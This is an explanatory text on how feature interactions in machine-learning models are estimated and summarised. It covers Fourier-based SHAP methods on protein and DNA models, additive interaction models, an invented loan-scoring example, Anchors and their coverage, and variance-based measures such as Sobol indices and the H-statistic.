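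Gorji and colleagues use such a formula to compute SHAP values, which are Shapley values where masked features take their values from a background sample. The usual definition requires a sum over all subsets of the features, but they proved a much simpler rule for a single parity function. The rule depends on how many features in the function's set differ between the input and a background row. If that number is odd, the function has opposite signs on the two rows, and the differing features share the change equally. If it is even, the sign is the same and every feature gets zero. Multiplying these values by the coefficients, adding over the sets and averaging over the background rows gives the SHAP values of the whole formula.

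In the example, when the input has all three features on and the background row has all three off, each single-feature function gives its feature 2 points and the pair's function gives nothing. Features 1 and 2 therefore each get 2 points, half of their joint effect.

The rule is exact for the sketch, but any gap between the sketch and the model carries over into every explanation.

### FourierShap on four data sets

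Gorji and colleagues tested their algorithm, FourierShap, on three protein data sets and one set of computer measurements in the first version of *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (2024). Entacmaea and avGFP record the brightness of fluorescent proteins with mutations at various sites. GB1 records the fitness of a protein that can have any of 20 amino acids at each of four sites. SGEMM records how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices under different settings.

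FourierShap accepts only on/off features. A feature with several values becomes several on/off features, one for each value, and exactly one of them should be on. Continuous features have to be split into ranges first.

| Data | On/off features | Model | Combinations that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | Neural network | All 8,192 |
| SGEMM | 40 | Neural network | At most 2.1 million of 1.1 trillion |
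| GB1 | 80 | Random forest | 160,000 of about $10^{24}$ |
| avGFP | 236 | Boosted trees | All |

The evidence is strongest for trees, because FourierShap can compute their coefficients directly from the tree structure, without sampling. In a separate test, Gorji and colleagues trained forests of 20 trees on all four data sets, with maximum depths from 3 to 8. They dropped small coefficients while keeping at least 99.95 percent of the sum of squared coefficients. The SHAP values from the shortened formula matched the exact ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. But trees have a limited number of coefficients by construction, and the limit can be very loose. For 20 trees of depth 8, it is about 1.3 million, while 13 on/off features have only 8,192 possible coefficients. FourierShap's speed advantage over other methods also shrank on the two larger data sets as the trees became deeper, because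 there were more coefficients to process.

For the neural networks, which had three hidden layers of 300 units, FourierShap has to estimate the coefficients from the network's outputs. The number of network runs grows in proportion to $nk$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number of coefficients the formula keeps. The search guarantees a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible for a formula of about that length. The fit may still be poor, because there may be no short formula that fits the network well.

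Gorji and colleagues measured the fit by comparing the sketch with the network on random combinations of on/off features. They plotted $R^2$ against the search's running time, which grows with the number of coefficients, but did not state how many coefficients the networks needed. The experiments therefore support the claim that a longer formula fits better, but do not establish how short an adequate formula can be.

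After the search, FourierShap took about 0.2 seconds to compute the SHAP values for 400 inputs and 400 background rows of the SGEMM data. KernelSHAP, the standard method that samples masks separately for each input, took 265 seconds. FourierShap was also more accurate on both networks than DeepLIFT, a fast method that uses a network's internal activations.

### A good fit on inputs that never occur

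FourierShap measures fit on random combinations of features, which is a problem for two of the four data sets. In GB1, a random combination of the 80 features switches on about ten amino acids at each site, but a real protein has only one, so nearly every test point is an impossible protein. In SGEMM, a random combination usually assigns several values to one setting or none at all, so most of those test points are impossible too. A sketch could fit the impossible points well and the few possible ones badly, or the reverse.

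Comparing SHAP values is a better test because it starts from real inputs and real background rows, but masking can still mix the two into impossible combinations, such as a site with two amino acids. Of the two networks, only the one for Entacmaea avoids this problem entirely. Its 8,192 possible inputs are few enough to run one by one, which makes it the cleanest case but also the one where a short formula is least needed. Gorji and colleagues used the full data to check their SHAP values on ten inputs against the exact formula.

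Even when every combination is possible, random inputs can be very different from the data. Suppose all the weights in the pair-weight model equal 1. A random input has about 500 of the 1,000 words present, whereas a real text in this example has five. On random inputs, a formula with only a constant and the 1,000 single-word coefficients has an $R^2$ of 0.9995, because the score depends almost entirely on how many words are present. This would suggest that the model has almost no interactions, although it has half a million. For a text of five words, the same formula gives about −122,000, while the true score is 10.

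### Why expect a network to be sparse?

Gorji and colleagues expect networks to have short formulas because of low-degree bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn functions whose large Fourier coefficients belong to small sets of inputs. The theory begins with a fully connected network that has extremely wide layers and random weights, which behaves like a random draw from a known distribution over functions. For on/off inputs, each draw is a sum of parity functions with random coefficients, and these coefficients tend to be smaller for larger sets. Yang and Salman proved this in 2019, separately for sets of even and odd size.

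Training changes the weights of such wide networks very little, and the theory predicts the same preference remains afterwards. Gorji and colleagues cite experiments in which networks of ordinary width were also less likely to learn high-order coefficients. They add the earlier counting argument that a function of degree $d$ on $n$ features has at most about $n^d$ coefficients.

This last step is the weakest because the limit is so loose. For avGFP, which has 236 sites, it still allows 2,190,907 coefficients when no set has more than three sites.

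A formula that leaves out all the high-order coefficients can also fit badly even when each one is small, because together they can account for much of the variance. Suppose a model has 40 features, and each pair's squared coefficient is a tenth of each single feature's. The 780 pairs together then account for nearly twice as much variance as the single features.

The theory also concerns wide, fully connected networks with on/off inputs and doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Low-degree bias is only a tendency, and a network can learn a high-order function if the data require it and training goes on long enough. The bias is a good reason to try a sketch on a small tabular network, but the fit has to be measured each time.

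### SHAP zero on DNA and proteins

Biological sequences are a more natural setting because each position always holds exactly one letter from a short alphabet. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) uses a Fourier expansion for such sequences, with four letters for DNA and twenty for proteins. Its basis functions take as many values as there are letters, spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane, instead of the two values +1 and −1. SHAP zero therefore runs the model only on proper sequences.

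SHAP zero finds the coefficients much as SPEX does. The number of runs grows as $sn^2$ for $s$ coefficients and $n$ positions. To explain one sequence, SHAP zero shifts the formula to make that sequence the reference point. It then calculates how the output changes when other letters replace the original letters, and averages over all possible replacements to get SHAP values and interactions.

Tsui and colleagues applied SHAP zero to three models. TIGER is a neural network that predicts how well a guide RNA, the molecule that directs a gene-editing enzyme, binds to its target. inDelphi predicts how a cell repairs DNA after an enzyme cuts it. Tranception is a protein language model, which they used to predict the fitness of a green fluorescent protein with changes at ten selected positions.

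| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and letters | 26 positions, 4 letters | 40 positions, 4 letters | 10 positions, 20 letters |
| Possible sequences | about $5 \times 10^{15}$ | about $10^{24}$ | about $10^{13}$ |
| Model runs for the sketch | 6 million | 4 million | 800,000 |
| Correlation with experiments, sketch | 0.58 | 0.74 | – |
| Correlation with experiments, single positions only | 0.44 | 0.37 | – |
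| Correlation with experiments, up to pairs | 0.48 | 0.47 | – |
| Correlation with KernelSHAP values | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The experimental comparison used 1,038 target sequences for TIGER and 84 for inDelphi, all held out from fitting. With only 84 sequences, the inDelphi correlation of 0.74 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.82, still above the 0.47 of the formula with pairs. The sketches therefore seem to capture useful interactions among three or more positions.

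For inDelphi, some of these interactions match a known repair mechanism. When the same short sequence appears on both sides of a cut, the cell may join the two copies, deleting one copy and the letters between them. Tsui and colleagues found that GC at both positions 17–18 and 21–22 raised the predicted share of repairs that shift the reading frame (the grouping of DNA letters into threes), because this repair deletes four letters. TC at both 18–19 and 21–22 lowered that share, because the repair deletes three letters and leaves the frame intact.

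The Fourier form can represent this kind of repetition with few coefficients. It needs 256 coefficients of equal size for an effect that requires four particular letters at four positions, but only 16 for an effect that requires positions 17 and 18 to hold the same two letters as 21 and 22, whatever those letters are. Whether a short sketch can describe inDelphi may therefore depend partly on how well the Fourier form matches the biology of DNA repair.

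### Does the sketch match the model?

A sketch can predict experiments well without being faithful to the model it came from. If TIGER's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the experiments, the sketch, whose correlation with them is 0.58, could have a correlation with TIGER anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.99. The sketch might reproduce TIGER almost perfectly, or it might capture a different part of what makes a guide RNA bind.

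The agreement with KernelSHAP is stronger evidence of fidelity, because KernelSHAP runs the model itself on masked versions of each sequence. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 mean that the two sets of SHAP values share about 70 percent of their variance, and for Tranception the figure is 94 percent. Even a perfect sketch would not reach 100 percent, because SHAP zero treats all letters as equally likely, whereas KernelSHAP draws replacement letters from real data, and in the protein data fewer than five of the twenty amino acids dominate. However, SHAP values combine many interactions into one number per position, so they can agree even when the underlying interactions differ.

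Tsui and colleagues compared SHAP zero's interactions with those from SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions separately for each sequence. For interactions that both methods found, the sizes correlated at 0.79 for TIGER, 0.74 for inDelphi and 0.61 for Tranception. For TIGER, these shared interactions made up 95 percent of SHAP zero's list but only 5 percent of SHAP-IQ's, which was therefore about 19 times as long.

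The extra interactions could be sampling noise in SHAP-IQ or real effects that the sketch left out. There is some evidence for noise, because more of SHAP zero's interactions lay where biologists expect them. For TIGER, about 52 percent were in the region where the guide first pairs with its target, compared with 34 percent of SHAP-IQ's. For inDelphi, 55 percent were within three letters of the cut, compared with 17 percent of SHAP-IQ's. But a neural network may also use interactions that make little biological sense. A direct test would compare the sketch's output with the model's on new sequences, both random and natural.

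Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes sparsity, and they suggest using more runs for denser models, but this becomes impractical when a model is too dense. The pair-weight model has half a million coefficients and 1,000 features, so $sn^2$ is about 500 billion.

### Models with a fixed list of interactions

Another approach is to train a model that is globally sparse from the start and see whether it loses accuracy. Additive models with selected pairs have the form

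$$v(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $P$ is a short list of pairs. A common way to train one is to fit a curve for each feature, rank the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and add the best ones. With 50 features and 20 selected pairs, the model has 70 components besides the constant, and no input can use any others. Such a model meets the stronger version of global sparsity, because the list and the functions are the same for all inputs.

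Enouen and Liu (2022) introduced sparse interaction additive networks, which also allow larger sets. They first train an ordinary neural network and run an interaction detector on it. They then select the strongest sets and train a new model with a small network for each one. On several large tabular data sets, the new model's accuracy was competitive with that of leading unrestricted methods.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on twenty tabular data sets, and likewise found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

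These results show that a short list of interactions is often enough for a tabular task. But an unrestricted network trained on the same task may use many interactions. For example, if two columns nearly always have the same value, a network can spread one effect over both columns and their pair, while a sparse model uses just one column. The two models make almost the same predictions on ordinary data. To learn whether the network itself has a short formula, we would have to train the sparse model on the network's outputs and measure how well it reproduces them.

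### Interactions that differ between regions

The polyhedron attention module, which Zhu, Dou and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and gives each region its own interactions, instead of using one fixed list. Within a region, it multiplies the expressions that define the region's boundaries, so both the features in an interaction and its order can change from one region to the next. Zhu and colleagues reported that it predicted better than existing methods on large data sets of online ad clicks.

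This suggests that it can help to let interactions vary, at least for click data, which have columns with very many possible values. It doesn't prove that a single formula would fail, since the module also differs from its competitors in other ways. A model with different interactions in different regions can also have a short global formula if there are few regions. Suppose a model uses the pair $bc$ when feature $a$ is on and the pair $de$ when it is off. Its output is

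$$a\,bc + (1-a)\,de = de + abc - ade,$$

which has only three terms for all inputs. However, two of them are of order three, so an additive model restricted to pairs could not represent it. With more switches, the number of terms can grow quickly, as it did for the multiplexer.

### Fixed positions and free text

The evidence for global sparsity is strongest for data with fixed positions and few values per position, such as mutations at known sites, short stretches of DNA and tables with a moderate number of categories. Each position means the same thing in every input, and putting any value at any position still gives an input that makes sense, or at least one the model can process normally. Even for these data, the evidence from neural networks comes from only a handful of models.

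Free text has neither property. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible versions, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If SHAP zero sampled from this space, its formula would describe how a language model responds to random strings of tokens. It could fit those responses well and still be useless for ordinary sentences, like the single-word formula for the pair-weight model.

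The formula would also be very long. In SHAP zero's expansion, an effect that requires one particular token at one position takes 50,000 coefficients, and one that requires two particular tokens takes 2.5 billion. In a text of 100 tokens, the phrase "not good" could begin at any of 99 positions. The formula would need separate terms for each position, although the model may well treat the phrase the same way at all of them.

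We could instead use one on/off feature for the presence of each word, but this would lose the word order, and switching on a random half of the vocabulary would not produce a text. SPEX avoids these problems because it uses masked versions of one real text, which stay fairly close to the original, but its formula applies only to that text.

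## What can an explanation of one prediction tell you about other inputs?

A list of AND interactions for one input gives the model's output on that input and every masked version of it. It doesn't cover inputs with new feature values, and it leaves out every interaction that involves a feature at its baseline value. The list may be right for many other inputs, but we can't tell which ones from the list alone. Researchers also drop small effects to keep the list short, so it is usually only approximate even on the masked versions.

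### Two loan applicants

An invented lender scores applicants on four on/off features and grants a loan at 50 points or more. Everyone starts with 40 points. Large debts ($d$) cost 20 points. A high income ($h$) adds 30, and 10 more if the applicant has large debts. But if the applicant is self-employed ($s$), the income counts only with audited accounts ($a$). As a formula,

$$v = 40 - 20d + (30h + 10hd)(1 - s + sa).$$

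Self-employment is a gating feature, meaning it has no effect of its own but switches another feature's effect on or off.

Ana is an employee with a high income and large debts. Ben has the same income and debts but is self-employed. Neither has audited accounts. The baseline is "off" for every feature, so masking all of them gives an employee with an ordinary income, no large debts and no audited accounts.

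Ana scores 60. She would score 70 with her debts masked, 20 with her income masked and 40 with both masked, so income and debts have a joint effect of 60 − 70 − 20 + 40 = 10. Ben scores 20. He would score 40 with his debts masked, and with them still masked, the same formula gives self-employment and high income a joint effect of 40 − 40 − 70 + 40 = −30.

| Set of features | Effect for Ana | Effect for Ben |
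|---|---|---|
| none (constant) | 40 | 40 |
| high income | 30 | 30 |
| large debts | −20 | −20 |
| high income, large debts | 10 | 10 |
| self-employed, high income | 0 | −30 |
| self-employed, high income, large debts | 0 | −10 |
| Total score | 60 | 20 |

Each list is exact for its own applicant and for all masked versions of that applicant. But if we use Ana's list to predict Ben's score, we get 60 instead of 20, which turns a refusal into an approval. Every effect in Ana's list has the right size for Ben, because with a fixed baseline the effects are values of global components. The whole error comes from the two interactions that include self-employment, which are zero for Ana because she is an employee.

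Ben's list, however, predicts Ana's score exactly, because masking his self-employment turns his application into hers. The list for an input with $m$ features that differ from the baseline gives the outputs for $2^m$ inputs. Ana's list therefore covers 4 of the 16 possible applicants, and Ben's covers 8. With 20 features of ten values each, a list covers at most about a million of the $10^{20}$ possible inputs.

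If we applied Ana's list to everyone, it would be right for 14 of the 16 possible applicants. It would be wrong only for self-employed people with high incomes and no audited accounts. A list can therefore be right for many inputs it doesn't cover, but we had to know the whole formula to find this out.

### What we can and can't infer

Removing a feature here means changing it to its baseline value, and the score then falls by the sum of the effects of all the sets that contain that feature. Without her high income, Ana would lose 30 + 10 points and score 20. Ben would lose 30 + 10 − 30 − 10 = 0 points, so his income makes no difference to his score, although it belongs to four interactions. If the baseline were the average income, the list would give Ana's score with an average income but not with a low one.

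We can't infer that the model ignores features missing from a list. Ana's list has no entry for self-employment, but becoming self-employed would lower her score by 40 points. We also can't infer that similar applicants get similar treatment, since Ana and Ben differ in only one feature but are treated differently. Even the two lists together leave out audited accounts, which would raise Ben's score from 20 to 60.

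A different baseline can reverse which features are missing from the explanation. If we explain Ana's score with Ben's application as the baseline, the only interaction is her not being self-employed, with an effect of +40. Her income and debts drop out because they are the same as Ben's.

A list of AND interactions also depends on the input's coordinates and not on its neighbourhood, like the Shapley values that Bordt and von Luxburg analysed, so it does not describe the model near that input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model with low error within a stated distance of the input, but the list has no such distance. If income were a number, Ana's list would cover her actual income and the baseline income, but not an income 1 percent higher than hers.

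### Why derivatives miss interactions

Derivatives describe the model very close to one input, but they can miss interactions entirely. The survey by Tsang and colleagues describes a common test based on the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. Two features interact if the square of this derivative, averaged over inputs, is above zero. Tsang and colleagues note that the test fails for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, so its second derivatives are zero at almost every input.

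A single unit is enough to see the problem. Take

$$v(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

With a baseline of zero, the input (1, 1) has an output of 1, and every masked version of it has an output of 0. The two features therefore have an AND interaction of size 1 and no individual effects. But the function is flat on one side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and has constant slopes on the other, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line, where it doesn't exist. A random input almost never falls exactly on the line, so the test finds no interaction.

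For a smooth function, the AND interaction of two features adds up the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle between the baseline $b$ and the input:

$$I(\{1,2\}\,|\,x) = \int_{b_1}^{x_1}\!\int_{b_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial t_1\,\partial t_2}\;dt_2\,dt_1.$$

In a ReLU network, the interactions this integral should capture occur at the boundaries between regions. Masking moves the input across those boundaries, whereas a derivative is computed at a single point. A network with thousands of units can therefore have interactions among most of its features even though its second derivatives are zero at almost every input.

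Replacing the ReLU with the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{10}\ln(1+e^{10z})$ fixes the mixed-derivative test, but an explanation of a single input can still miss the interaction. At (1, 1), the AND interaction is 0.86, while the mixed derivative is only about 0.0005. Averaging over many inputs would reveal the interaction, because some of them lie close to the line $z = 0$, where the mixed derivative is large.

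First derivatives have a similar weakness. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider functions that are linear apart from tiny, steep wiggles. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. The slope at one input is therefore almost no help in predicting the output at another.

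### Anchors and coverage

You can show how far an explanation applies by stating it as a rule and measuring how many inputs the rule covers. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed this because users of methods such as LIME may think an explanation applies to new cases when it doesn't. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of one input, but it doesn't show where the formula stops working.

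An anchor is a set of conditions $A$ that the input $x$ meets and that is nearly always enough for the model's decision $f(x)$. For inputs $z$ drawn from a chosen distribution,

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,z \text{ meets } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ meets } A\big).$$

The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. Among the rules that reach 95 percent precision, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

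Suppose all 16 kinds of loan applicant are equally common. The rule "high income" covers half of them, and the model approves 75 percent of those. Adding "not self-employed" raises the precision to 100 percent and lowers the coverage to 25 percent. Ana's anchor therefore contains the gating feature that her list of AND interactions leaves out. Ben's anchor is "self-employed, no audited accounts", which has the same precision and coverage. However, if only 4 percent of people with high incomes were self-employed, "high income" alone would reach the required precision. Ana's anchor would then apply to Ben too and wrongly predict that the model approves him.

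Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users, who applied each explanation to new rows of three data sets about salaries, re-arrests and loans. Average precision was 93.4 to 99.7 percent for anchors and 65.7 to 81.0 percent for LIME explanations applied to every row. But the average anchor covered only 1.1 to 28.6 percent of the rows. Coverage was lowest for a neural network that predicted re-arrests, where an anchor for one person applied to about one in 90 others.

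They then asked 26 students to predict a model's decisions on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". The table gives the results before the students saw any explanation and after they saw one.

| | Salaries | Re-arrests | Questions about image 1 | Questions about image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, no explanation | 54.8% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Correct predictions, LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
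| Correct predictions, anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| Cases predicted, no explanation | 79.6% | 63.5% | 39.8% | 30.8% |
| Cases predicted, LIME | 89.2% | 55.4% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Cases predicted, anchor | 43.1% | 24.6% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

Students with anchors made fewer predictions and were usually right. Re-arrests were an exception at first, because LIME users were just as accurate and predicted more than twice as many cases. After a second explanation, their accuracy fell to 72.9 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for anchor users. The study had few students, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern that people overestimated how far a LIME explanation applied.

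Coverage also depends on the distribution of inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues filled in the rest of each row from real data, so precision and coverage apply to other plausible people. For text, they replaced words with similar ones, so an anchor's precision is measured on variants of one sentence and may not carry over to other reviews. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of computing coverage.

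Anchors can become very narrow near a decision boundary. When the model gave one person a 57 percent chance of a high salary, the anchor had nine conditions. The model's complexity seems to matter too. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), anchors had relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for a more complex boosted-tree model.

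Two anchors can also give opposite predictions for the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated their experiments and found conflicts for all twelve combinations of data set and model. Between 0.25 and 9.4 percent of anchor pairs with different predictions could apply to the same input. These conflicts may affect few real people, because the researchers checked only whether an input could meet both rules. If two conflicting anchors each have 95 percent precision and cover 10 percent of applicants, at most 1 percent of applicants can meet both.

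### What does a wider guarantee cost?

An explanation usually has to include more features to guarantee a prediction over a wider range of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measured this on heart disease data by finding sets of features that, when fixed, guarantee the model's prediction as the other features vary. The average set contained 29.1 percent of the features when the others could change only slightly, and 61.2 percent when they could take any value in the range of the training data.

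An explanation of fixed length usually becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) tested five-term formulas on regions of different sizes, from the whole input space down to versions of one input with about a seventh of its features changed. The formulas were more accurate on smaller regions for every data set except COMPAS, where the model had little local structure. In theory, a global explanation may have to be much longer than a local one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives bounds in which the length of a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. For a fixed number of features, the length of a local explanation grows only logarithmically as the model becomes steeper or the permitted error becomes smaller.

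Günther and colleagues asked whether a local explanation without any such guarantee reveals anything about the rest of the model. They start with all the functions the model could be, keep those that match its prediction for the input, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the complexity of the set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels on a sample of inputs.

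| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the input | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |

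The proof for SHAP values relies on the fact that they depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. With continuous features, other inputs in a random sample almost never share an exact value with the explained input, so a deep enough tree can fit any labels on the sample and still produce the required SHAP values. The same reasoning applies to AND interactions, since the masked versions of an input are also a vanishingly small part of a continuous space. In the loan example, however, Ana's masked versions are real kinds of applicant, so her list rules out many possible models.

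This definition of "informative" is very strict. An anchor with 95 percent precision fails the test for deep trees because the exceptions could lie anywhere, yet a user who relies on the anchor will still be right 95 percent of the time. The results show that an explanation can't guarantee anything about particular other inputs unless we also know that the model is simple or smooth, but explanations of trained models may still be useful in practice. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could report a radius within which the explanation changes slowly, and prove that this makes slopes informative for any function with limited slopes.

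### When one case is enough

Someone who has been refused a loan may not need to know how the model treats anyone else. Ben's list shows that his income would have added 40 points if he had not been self-employed. He can check whether the lender recorded his employment correctly, or object that the rule is unfair to self-employed people. A summary of the whole model might be less useful to him, because "a high income adds 30 to 40 points" is true of most applicants but not of him.

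Günther and colleagues reply to this defence that explanation methods already run the model on other inputs, so their results always depend on how it behaves there. They would judge a method by how its explanations for many inputs fit together. This is a good argument about how to test methods, but it doesn't show that Ben needs an explanation that also works for Ana. It does mean he can check his own explanation. The claim that self-employment lowered his score by 40 points is also a claim about Ana's score, and the lender can test it by running the model on her application.

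Checking one explanation this way doesn't establish that the method is reliable. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue that isolated examples are too weak a test and ask for documented samples that represent the people affected, including those close to a decision boundary. They also argue that someone who wants to challenge the values behind a decision needs more than a description of how the model reached it.

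Ben may also want to know how to get the loan. His list suggests that he would have to become an employee, but submitting audited accounts would raise his score by the same 40 points. The lender could discover this by running the model on his application with audited accounts added, but not by masking parts of the application, because no masked version includes audited accounts.

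## How can the interactions of many inputs be summarised?

A lender that explains every decision separately ends up with thousands of lists like Ana's and Ben's. Describing the whole model requires combining these lists, and the method used can change which interaction looks most important. A short summary works if a few interactions account for most of the effects on most inputs, but if thousands of interactions each matter on only a few inputs, it leaves out nearly all of them.

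### Five ways to rank three interactions

In an invented example with three interactions, A has an effect of 1 on half of the inputs and no effect on the rest. B has an effect of 10 on one input in a thousand. C has an effect of +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. An interaction counts as salient here if its effect exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
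| Activation frequency | 50% | 0.1% | 100% | C, A, B |
| Mean effect | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Variance of the effect | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Largest absolute effect | 1 | 10 | 1 | B, then A and C |

Each of the three comes first under at least one rule.

Counting needs only the active set of each input and gives one frequency per interaction. GLIDER does this for sets of columns. Counting discards the size and sign of every effect, so B would keep its rank even if its effect were 10,000. The ranking also depends on the threshold. Raising it to 2 removes A and C, leaving only B.

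The mean effect keeps the direction of an interaction, but positive and negative effects cancel, so C ranks last even though it changes the output on every input. Averaging absolute effects avoids the cancellation but loses the direction. It also can't distinguish a large, rare effect from a small, common one. B gets 0.01, the same as an interaction with an effect of 0.01 on every input.

Variance gives more weight to large effects because it squares them. B's mean absolute effect is 2 percent of A's, but its variance is 40 percent of A's and would exceed A's if B's effect were 16 instead of 10. However, an interaction with the same effect on every input has zero variance, no matter how large the effect is.

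Ranking by largest effect is the only method that puts B first. But the largest effect comes from a single input, so one measurement error can put an unimportant interaction at the top of the list.

### Averages that cancel

The most common plot of a feature's effect is the partial dependence curve, which is a signed average. You take one input, change one feature step by step while the others stay fixed, and record the output to get a curve for that input. You then average these curves over many inputs.

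Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) show in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* how misleading a partial dependence curve can be. They trained a small neural network on data in which the output has a slope of 3 in the first feature if the third feature is positive, and −3 otherwise. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was almost flat. Someone who saw only this curve would conclude that the feature hardly matters, although moving it from −1 to 1 changes a typical output by about 6.

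In the decomposition by Hiabu and colleagues, where masked features take their values from the data, a feature's partial dependence curve equals its own global component plus a constant, so the curve leaves out every interaction.

The usual importance score for a feature is its average absolute SHAP value, but effects may cancel within each SHAP value before the absolute value is taken. Hiabu and colleagues propose averaging the absolute value of each component separately. They tested this with boosted trees on the function $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$. SHAP importance was equal for $x_1$ and $x_3$ and lower for $x_2$ and $x_4$. The separate averages showed that $x_1$ acts only alone, $x_2$ and $x_4$ act only through interactions, and $x_3$ does both.

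For pairs of features, *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) adds up absolute SHAP interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two features on the model's output for one input. It then divides each pair's sum by the total for all pairs that include the same feature. Interactions with age, for example, could make up 60 percent of a feature's total. This percentage doesn't show whether the interactions are large compared with the model's output, or whether they raise or lower it.

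### Shares of the variance

Functional analysis of variance starts from the model and a distribution of inputs, and measures how much of the output's variation comes from each set of features. If the features are independent, the component for a set $S$ is

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(X)\,\big|\,X_T = x_T\big].$$

This is the Harsanyi formula with an average over the missing features in place of a baseline. The components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Dividing each one by the total gives the Sobol index of the set, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

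$$\text{Sobol}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,f_S(X_S)}{\mathrm{Var}\,v(X)}.$$

When features are on/off and all inputs are equally likely, these components are the terms of the global Fourier expansion. A set's Sobol index is then its squared coefficient divided by the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms except the constant.

A Sobol index measures a share of the output's variance, whereas the variance in the table above measures the spread of an AND effect. The model $x_1x_2$ has a single AND interaction with a zero baseline, but if each feature is on half the time, the first feature, the second feature and the pair each get a third of the variance. These shares change with the data even when the model stays the same. The pair's share is 98 percent if each feature is on 1 percent of the time, and 0.5 percent if each is on 99 percent of the time.

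Correlated features cause another problem. If a model adds two on/off features that always have the same value and are on half the time, its output has a variance of 1. Each feature alone has a variance of 0.25, so half of the total belongs to neither one separately. Ferrere and colleagues mention Shapley effects as a way to divide this shared part among the features. Any such division gives one number per feature, which mixes the effects of correlation and interactions.

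A share can also change when the interaction itself doesn't. The H-statistic, a common measure for pairs, divides the variance of the pair's interaction by the variance of the two features' joint effect, which includes their separate effects. Suppose two independent features are +1 or −1 with equal probability. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the squared H-statistic is 1/3. For $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 + x_1x_2$, it is 0.98, although the interaction is the same. In a simulation from the REPID paper, Herbinger and colleagues found values close to 1 for two pairs with small separate effects, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

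Ferrere and colleagues tested how much of a trained model low-order components can reproduce, using formulas with single features only or with single features and pairs. Across six tabular data sets, the fit ranged from an $R^2$ of 0.66 to 1.00. Single features were enough to reproduce a random forest that classifies mushrooms. On the GB1 protein data, adding pairs still left a third of the variance unexplained for both boosted trees and a neural network. On the avGFP protein data, single features reproduced 97 percent of the variance for boosted trees but only 72 percent for a network. A summary of one model may therefore be a poor guide to another model trained on the same data.

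These fits were measured on the same full data sets that Ferrere and colleagues used to estimate the formulas. Overfitting probably isn't the main concern, since the avGFP formula has 233 coefficients besides the constant and the data contain 54,025 proteins. But the formulas can be long. The one for GB1 uses 80 on/off features, so it can contain up to 3,240 single features and pairs.

### Plotting every component

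Plotting the components of the model's full decomposition loses the least information. This gives a curve for each single feature, a surface for each pair, and a set of surfaces for each triple.

Hiabu and colleagues plotted the effects of single features, pairs and triples in boosted trees that predict bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a strong effect by itself, with peaks at commuting times, while whether it was a working day had none. The pair plots showed that on working days people rent more bikes in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. The triple plots showed that temperature and hour interact more strongly on non-working days. A ranking by single-feature effects would have put the working-day feature last despite these interactions.

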